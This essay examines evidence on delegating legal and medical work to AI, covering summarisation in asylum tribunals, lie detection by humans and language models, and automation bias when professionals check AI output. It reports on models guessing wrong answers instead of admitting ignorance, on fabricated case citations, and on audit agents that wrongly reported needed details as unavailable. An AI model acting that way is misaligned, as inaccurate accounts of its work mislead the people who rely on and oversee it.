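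Medical researchers have since measured language models on similar work. A systematic review gathers every study on a question, and someone has to screen thousands of abstracts to decide which to include. Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) built a system on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini that kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while the usual pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. The system discarded ineligible studies about as reliably as the human reviewers did.

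The researchers also reran 12 published reviews. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. When the researchers recalculated the combined results, two reviews gained a statistically significant finding and one lost it. This is among the clearest evidence that retrieval can change a conclusion, in this case probably by correcting people's omissions. It supports delegating retrieval, at least where someone has defined relevance precisely and measured recall.

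An average of 96.7% still means missing about one relevant item in 30, and that item could be the paragraph about bribes. The Home Office's asylum tool also searches country notes that are themselves summaries of other reports, so it produces what Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls "summaries of summaries". If a civil servant left the bribes out of the country note, even a perfect search of the notes could not recover them.

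A language model that finds nothing may also make something up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and records how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

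These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions, while one that knows 40% and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest is wrong on 6%. The test also measures general knowledge, not how well an assistant searches the documents in a case file. The results still suggest that anyone buying a search tool has reason to check whether it reports when the documents don't contain an answer. For example, if the twelve reports contain nothing about strike organisers in the teacher's province, the assistant needs to make that clear to the tribunal.

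### A score that amounts to a decision

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a preparatory step that largely determined the outcome. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. One lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company explained its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

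The Court disagreed in December 2023. It held that if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision restricted by Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan applicant who had a poor score.

The Court also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything, or from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data.

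The reasoning depends on how closely the outcome follows the machine's output, rather than on who signs the decision. It is harder to apply to summaries. A score points towards approval or refusal, but a two-page chronology is compatible with either, so nobody can measure how often the decision follows it. To detect a summary's influence, a tribunal would have to give different judges different summaries of the same file and compare their decisions. The ruling does not bind British courts. Under UK law, as revised in 2025, the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement in the decision, and a caseworker who read only the summary would have trouble meeting that test too.

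### Clerks select too

*Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026), a column by a University of Ottawa law professor, examines how the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, released a week earlier, treat judges' use of AI summaries. The obvious reply to objections is that judges have always worked from summaries, and that the people who write them also choose what to include.

The US Supreme Court is an extreme example. It receives thousands of requests a year to hear a case and accepts fewer than a hundred. Since the 1970s, most justices have pooled their clerks, and each request gets one memo, written by a single clerk for all the justices in the pool. If the memo omits what makes a case important, several justices may miss it. Samuel Alito left the pool in 2008 and has since had his own clerks review the requests.

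The fair comparison is therefore between an AI summary and a human one. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays written by physicians with ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Doctors who did not know which summaries were the AI's rated the two sets about equally good overall. The AI's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 for the physicians'. A newer model might well make fewer errors than the physicians, and a hospital that accepted the physicians' error rate would then have little reason to reject the model for its errors.

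Some courts already treat the two kinds of summary differently. At one Canadian court, law clerks may use AI-generated summaries to navigate a case but may not cite them, according to Canadian Lawyer. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges in Britain have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot that produces case outlines and summaries. If the teacher had applied in Britain, one model might have summarised her interview for the caseworker who refused her, and another might now outline the appeal for her judge. The outline would help to correct errors in the summary only if the second model or the judge went back to the interview transcript.

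A judge can also ask a clerk what they left out and why. What an AI tool leaves out depends largely on its instructions, which someone writes once and uses for every case. A tool told to "summarise the reasons for the claim" would probably drop the correction on page 63, while one told to "list every date and any later change to it" would probably keep it. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions for its summarising tool, so claimants and their lawyers cannot find out which kind it uses.

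## Whether people judge credibility well enough to keep that task

Even people who would let an assistant search and summarise tend to want a person to judge credibility. Judge McNall thought *Evans v HMRC* suited AI help partly because he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The usual reason given is that a judge who sees and hears a witness learns something that no document shows.

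That reason applies to only part of the task. The judge in the schoolteacher's appeal can assess her manner, such as a long pause or a lowered gaze, which requires seeing her in person or on a screen. The judge can also check whether her account is consistent by comparing March on page 14 with May on page 61, and both with the doctor's letter and the country reports. Most of this comparison requires only the documents.

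### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

In pooled studies, police officers, judges and other professionals who assess whether people are lying were only slightly better than laypeople at telling lies from truths, averaging 55.5% accuracy compared with 54.2%. Neither experience nor confidence was associated with greater accuracy.

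People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, according to Levine (2018). In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because behaviour contains too few reliable ones. They concluded that weak signs explain most of the failure, in which case teaching judges to look for better signs can't help much. They also note that individuals barely differ in skill, so a judge who claims to be unusually good at spotting liars is probably mistaken.

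The participants in these experiments were typically students with little to lose, and the people judging them had no case file. According to truth-default theory, people believe one another unless something makes them suspicious, and the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions (Markowitz and Levine, 2026, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*). The 54% figure therefore measures how well people detect lies by watching and listening alone, and is a much weaker guide to how well a judge does when able to check a story against documents and ask the witness to explain a gap.

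Demeanour is even harder to read in an asylum hearing, where the judge may need an interpreter and may not share the claimant's culture. In *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered whether a long delay between an asylum hearing and the ruling had made the credibility findings unsafe. Lord Justice Leggatt gave little weight to the concern that the judge's memory of the claimant's demeanour had faded. He thought conclusions from demeanour were usually unreliable, and said judges should concentrate on whether testimony is consistent and fits the other evidence.

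### Honest accounts that do not match

Comparing accounts can mislead too, because honest people contradict themselves. Jane Herlihy and colleagues (2002) interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice about the same events. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had little reason to invent anything, but their two accounts often differed. Peripheral details changed more often than central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews. A judge who treated every changed date as a sign of lying would disbelieve many truthful people, perhaps including the schoolteacher.

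Even so, people do better when they examine a statement systematically. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled accuracy of about 70% for methods in which trained people score a statement for features such as its amount of detail. Interviewing techniques that make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Many of these methods have had only small trials, and some of those trials tested a scoring rule on the same statements used to develop it, so the true figures may be lower.

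In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, defends human credibility judgment with the story of Solomon, who proposed cutting a disputed baby in two and gave it to the woman who would sooner lose the child than see it die. Buckland regards this as a judgment of credibility based on shared human emotions. But Solomon relied on a test to which a mother and an impostor would respond differently, which has more in common with the interviewing techniques than with judging the women by their manner.

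Ordinary judges are less consistent than the story suggests. Buckland also cites a study in which one American judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, although these figures don't show how much of the gap came from the judges disagreeing about whom to believe.

### Language models as lie detectors

Language models are about as bad as people at judging whether a statement is true. Markowitz and Levine tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. Overall accuracy was 54.6%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the newer models tested were not dramatically better than the older ones.

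The researchers also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy only ranged from 51% to 59% across the theories, but the share of statements the models labeled as truthful varied greatly, from 32% with a theory that treats uncheckable details as suspicious to 88% with truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that when the models had no useful information, a theory gave them a rule for choosing an answer but did not help them find such information.

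The setting can also change which errors a model makes. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. It tended to believe people talking about their friends and disbelieve people being questioned about cheating. An asylum interview is more like the questioning. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, tended to believe statements when the instructions were simple. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them more likely to judge statements deceptive, and larger models were not notably more accurate.

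Studies report much higher accuracy for programs trained specifically to classify statements. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of such research, up to early 2025, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without training them for the task.

Some of that 74.4% probably reflects flawed tests. About a quarter of the research reports used the same set of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart. Only 12% of reports used statements that anyone could verify. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points on average when researchers tested a program on a different dataset, and in some studies it fell to chance when the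 subject changed.

Court data may also be mislabeled. Markowitz and Levine describe a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% on trial transcripts, but researchers had inferred from court outcomes which witnesses were lying. A model that matches those labels may have learned to agree with courts, including when they were wrong. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) compared 13 models on two legal and five general datasets and also found that performance depended heavily on the type of material.

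*Lie detection and language models*, by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026), however, reports up to 94% accuracy at detecting whether speakers secretly liked or disliked someone when the model had enough information. The recordings came from the same collection as the opinions about friends in Markowitz and Levine's test. Each speaker had made both true and false statements about people they liked and disliked. Context may therefore matter more than the choice of model, but a tribunal rarely has statements from the claimant that it already knows to be true or false.

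Even a tool with average accuracy would cause trouble if most claimants were honest. Suppose it correctly classifies 74% of lies and 74% of truths, and 1,000 people apply for protection.

| Claimants who are lying | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 370 | 130 | 26% |
| 100 | 74 | 234 | 76% |

Nobody knows the real proportion of liars, so an official who saw a flag could not work out how much it meant.

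Border agencies have tried lie detection anyway. Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software analysed their facial movements. The developers' published test involved only about 30 volunteers. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept answered its 16 questions honestly at the Serbian–Hungarian border, and the system rated four of the answers false. One traveller's experience can't establish an error rate, and the project published too little to establish one another way. The EU's AI Act now classes lie detectors for migration and border authorities as high-risk but does not ban them, and it treats tools that help assess the reliability of evidence in asylum applications the same way.

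### What people do with an accusing algorithm

A tribunal might show the judge an algorithm's verdict as advice only. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how such advice affects people. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on true and false statements about weekend plans. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies.

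| Arrangement | Statements called lies | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| Everyone sees its prediction | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| People may buy its prediction for 5p | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Without help, people were reluctant to accuse anyone. When everyone saw the prediction, they accepted it 87% of the time when it indicated truth but only 40% of the time when it indicated a lie. When people had to buy the prediction, about a third did, and these buyers made accusations in 85% of the cases where it indicated a lie. The buyers did not seem more suspicious by nature, since people in another group who asked for the prediction but could not have it accused others at about the usual rate.

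von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto it, though buyers also seemed to want greater accuracy. The team advises policymakers to reconsider lie detection for matters such as asylum claims, according to Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds*.

People can also lower accuracy by overriding good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), 373 people judged whether statements about events such as operations and car accidents were truthful. They saw predictions from an invented AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time, and departed furthest from those predictions when it was most confident that someone was lying. With the more accurate version, participants scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5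 is chance and 1 is perfect, while its predictions alone scored 0.90.

The participants were members of the public, and their judgments had no consequences for the people they judged. An official who refuses claims every week may find it easier to disbelieve someone. Still, the two experiments give a tribunal little reason to expect a judge to reliably correct a lie detector's mistakes, since some people follow its accusations and others reject even correct ones.

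### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence analysts rarely meet the informants whose reports they use, so they must judge credibility without seeing how the informant behaves. Many use the Admiralty Code, which defence and security agencies adopted in the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). Analysts grade the source's reliability from A to F, based mainly on its record, and each report's credibility from 1 to 6, based mainly on whether it makes sense and whether independent sources confirm it. A grade of F or 6 means that the analyst cannot judge.

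Separate scales for the source and the report let an analyst record that a trustworthy informant passed on a false rumour (A5, say) or that satellite images confirmed a habitual liar's story (E1). An assistant could help with both grades by counting how often an informant's past reports proved correct and by checking whether two apparently independent reports came from the same person.

Analysts have trouble treating the two scales separately. In two experiments with 25 and 27 professional analysts, David Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked how likely information was to be accurate, given its two grades. When the grades conflicted, analysts agreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers. These are the cases in which an agency most needs two scales. The experiments tested how analysts interpret grades that someone else has assigned, so errors in assigning the grades would add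 to the problem.

### A judge who never heard the witnesses

Courts have delegated credibility judgments to human subordinates for decades. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man facing a firearms charge asked the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents. He and the agents gave conflicting accounts of what they had promised him. A magistrate, a judicial officer who assists federal trial judges, heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended admitting the statements. The trial judge agreed without hearing the witnesses.

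The US Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four. The majority held that the statute required the judge to make a fresh determination, but not to hold a fresh hearing. The judge could read the record and recall the witnesses if necessary, and still made the final decision.

In his dissent in *United States v. Raddatz*, Justice Potter Stewart objected that the transcript contained two irreconcilable accounts, neither of them implausible, and no better evidence for choosing between them. He argued that the judge therefore needed to see the witnesses' demeanour, "the one kind of evidence that no written record can ever reveal". Research on lie detection weakens this argument, since hearing the witnesses might have only slightly improved the judge's chances of telling which account was true. But Stewart was right that the judge had little basis for an independent view and in practice relied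 on the magistrate's.

A judge who hasn't heard the witnesses can adopt a magistrate's findings on credibility but can't safely overturn them. In *United States v. Raddatz*, the majority accepted that rejecting such findings without hearing the witnesses would raise "serious questions", as Powell notes in his partial dissent. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later ruled that a judge had been wrong to do so.

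*Raddatz* shows that the law does not always require the decision-maker to judge witnesses in person. It is a weak precedent for delegating that task to AI, because the magistrate was a public official who had questioned people face to face. Unlike the judge, who delegated the hearing, a tribunal with an AI assistant would more sensibly keep the hearing and delegate some of the paperwork.

### The part an assistant could take

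The evidence supports letting an assistant compare accounts and report what it finds, without judging honesty. Loconte and colleagues similarly suggest that software could identify meaningful features of a statement and leave the conclusion to a person. In the teacher's case, the assistant could list every date, name and place that changes, with page numbers, and mark which details another document confirms or contradicts. It could also suggest questions for the hearing.

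The list would have to include explanations, such as the teacher's correction on page 63, as well as contradictions. The tribunal would also need to measure how many discrepancies and corrections the assistant misses, because studies that ask a model to label a statement true or false don't measure this.

A person would then ask the teacher about any unexplained contradiction and listen to her answer. The teacher may be owed a human hearing, and her reply may supply evidence that nobody had, even if the judge is bad at spotting lies. These reasons don't justify giving much weight to how nervous she looks while replying.

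Someone must also decide how much doubt to tolerate, since a more sceptical judge will accept fewer false claims but reject more honest claimants. In Markowitz and Levine's experiment, the balance between those two errors depended heavily on the theory in the models' instructions. If a tribunal let such a model judge credibility, whoever wrote its instructions would set the standard of proof.

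## Whether professionals catch errors in the work they delegate

Almost every rule that lets professionals use AI also requires them to check its output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this safeguard depends on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers can test how well professionals check an AI assistant's work by planting errors in it and counting how many they catch.

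### Why careful readers miss errors

People become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for tools in simulated images of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are also rare in a good assistant's work. If a judge reads 20 AI summaries a month and 1% are seriously wrong, the judge will see a bad one about every five months.

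The assistant's answer also affects what the reader looks for. A doctor who has just read "probably a stomach virus" may then look for signs of a stomach virus. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI whose answers were sometimes wrong. People accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The participants were not professionals working in their own field.

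*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions are even harder to catch, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A reader might notice a wrong date in the schoolteacher's chronology because it looks odd beside the other dates, but nothing in the chronology would show that her correction on page 63 had been left out.

### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

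In a 2025 simulation, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the US Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

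*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

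In the invented example of the judge's chronology, delegation was worthwhile only if checking caught more than 40% of errors. At most 35% of these doctors caught any one error. The experiment was small, and it doesn't show how many of them would have missed the ketoacidosis when replying without a draft. They also knew that no real patient would come to harm. But more than a fifth of the drafts had errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate, which should have made the errors easier to catch.

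Doctors seem more critical of AI drafts in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots, many of which used GPT-4, adopted few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. But a doctor can edit a draft without catching its errors, for example by shortening it and leaving in an inaccurate detail. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and tested drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask relevant follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details.

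Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

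| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because both groups had sound advice on the other three cases. If the whole drop came from the cases with errors, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

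The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were at the start.

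Checking catches some kinds of error better than others. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors tend to be wrong words, which may clash with the rest of the sentence, whereas the doctors in the message simulation had to notice a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

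### How much experience protects a reader

Two experiments compared people with different amounts of experience reading medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

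*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the other experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | The same scans rated clear, with a false AI finding |
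|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It seemed to protect the most experienced readers of brain scans completely, though each figure for brain scans comes from only 30 readings. Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures show how strongly a believable suggestion can influence a reader, but they don't predict error rates in a clinic, because radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of scans.

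Warnings about an AI system don't reliably help professionals catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Lawyers, judges and auditors

Evidence about lawyers comes mainly from errors that reached a court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings that cited invented authorities. The number grew each year, despite predictions that better models and court sanctions would reduce it. Lawyers wrote some of these filings, and people representing themselves wrote others. The count does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations people removed before filing. The filers probably didn't check at all, since a search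 of a legal database would usually expose a nonexistent case.

A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than a made-up case. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked a commercial legal AI tool whether Missouri recognises a defence of temporary insanity. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but the case did not support the answer. Anyone who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the error.

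Courts have ordered people to review AI-assisted work carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the New York court system's rules on AI and concludes that they rely on process instead of evidence. Under the rules, legal aid programmes must track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise their own tests.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment with judges, tests their checking only indirectly because it planted no errors for them to find. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and case law, with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved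 about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of judges' writing rose slightly.

If judges had been approving many obvious mistakes, appeals would probably have risen. But a party can appeal against an omission only if they know about it. The training also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify, and towards improving text. The result is therefore better evidence for teaching judges to delegate work they can check than for the claim that they check everything well.

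Omissions in audit work can look convincing. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared AI agents' working papers with reference papers prepared by auditors. Some agents had read only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed were unavailable. One agent checked a schedule of shipping deadlines, but the missing details were in the full shipping log. A partner who read only "details not available" would have no reason to doubt it. The auditors found the error because they had reference papers and repeated some of the work.

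### When the machine stops analysing and starts choosing

Older research on automation asked whether it matters which stage of the work a machine does. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared designs with different degrees of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and monitoring industrial processes. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more of the work within a stage, or if it did later stages in the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in which selecting an action comes after analysing information.

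The researchers then compared this ranking with a ranking of how well people performed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments in which automation moved from analysing to selecting |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it broke down and people took over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

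More automation helped when it worked but hurt when it failed, most clearly once the machine began choosing the action. The researchers suggest that people who still choose actions themselves understand the situation better, and so cope better when the automation fails.

This gives some support to dividing the work by function, with AI doing the analysis and a person making the decision. But the support is weaker than the Kendall's tau of −0.90 suggests, because tau measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how far it fell. Six experiments spanned the boundary between analysing and selecting, but their listed results indicate that only two measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers also found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

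The findings apply only partly to language models. Most participants were students, and the systems broke down completely, so people knew they had to take over. A language model that misreads a transcript still produces a fluent summary, and a judge who doesn't notice the error won't take over. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

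The newer evidence fits the general pattern. The faulty patient messages and mammogram ratings gave readers a finished conclusion, and most accepted it. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, novices who saw evidence without a verdict coped better with the AI's mistakes. But a summary can also mislead people at the analysis stage, before they see a recommendation. Researchers could compare the two risks by planting the same omission in a summary for one group of judges and in a draft ruling for another.

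### Losing the skill that checking requires

People may also become worse at a task if they stop doing it unaided. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months after the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, down from 28.4% in the three months before.

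The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. It also measured what doctors did without AI while they were still using it for other patients, so they may have been relying on a prompt that was temporarily missing, without having lost any skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. From 2021 to 2025, thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with version 2 of the AI system GI Genius, then without it again. The trial counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

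| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI, but the uncertainty is wide. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise to about 31%. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline either, and note that it has the same weakness.

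AI may help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, though the study included only six doctors.

In law, Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a randomised study of about 100 students. Those who used AI to combine several legal sources into a summary of a rule did that task 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on a later legal analysis that everyone completed without AI. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, according to Midwest Frontier AI. They may have done better on the later analysis because they had better notes to work from, and a short sequence of tasks cannot show the effects of years of delegation. When everyone used AI to revise their work, some of the stronger drafts became worse.

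Together, these studies do not establish that AI erodes skill, but the question matters for any task reserved for people. Judges learn to assess asylum claims partly by reading many transcripts. A judge who has read enough of them may know that truthful people often correct a date several pages later, and so may look for a correction when a chronology lists only a contradiction. A judge who has read only chronologies has had less chance to learn this. The radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions had long experience, and an institution that delegates all its preparation may produce fewer people with that kind of experience.

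### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to require people to form their own view before they see the assistant's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs meant to make people think, using a simulated AI that recommended changes to meals. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when they were just shown the AI's explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy staff may avoid them.

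Forming a judgment before seeing the assistant's answer helps only when the assistant is wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. The researchers had planted no errors, and the AI was usually right. A judge who read the whole transcript before consulting the assistant would also save no time.

To counter the loss of vigilance, a tribunal could seed errors, putting a known mistake into one summary in 20 and telling the judge about it before the judge decides the case. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find targets when they became rare again. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees experience a diagnostic aid's failures during practice. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than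 others, though not completely. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis used this kind of training, so better preparation might have reduced the losses it reports.

People who practice on deliberately planted errors learn to find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If every planted error is a wrong date, judges will become good at checking dates but may be no better at noticing that a paragraph about bribes is missing.

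Another approach is to make checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently help. But in experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made those answers much easier to check. Linking each sentence of a summary to a page of the transcript should help for the same reason, though it would not help readers notice what the summary omits.

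*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a software tool that points out possible omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected citation errors. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All the models struggled with the subtler errors. Lawyers may get used to dismissing false alarms and dismiss a real one, or stop looking for errors when they receive no warning.

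Someone has to read the full source to find omissions that the software doesn't flag and the reader doesn't suspect. Reading the source for every case removes most of the saving, but reading it for a random sample of cases shows how often the assistant fails. When the Home Office checked a sample of its interview summaries, for example, the results suggested many more faults than caseworkers had reported.

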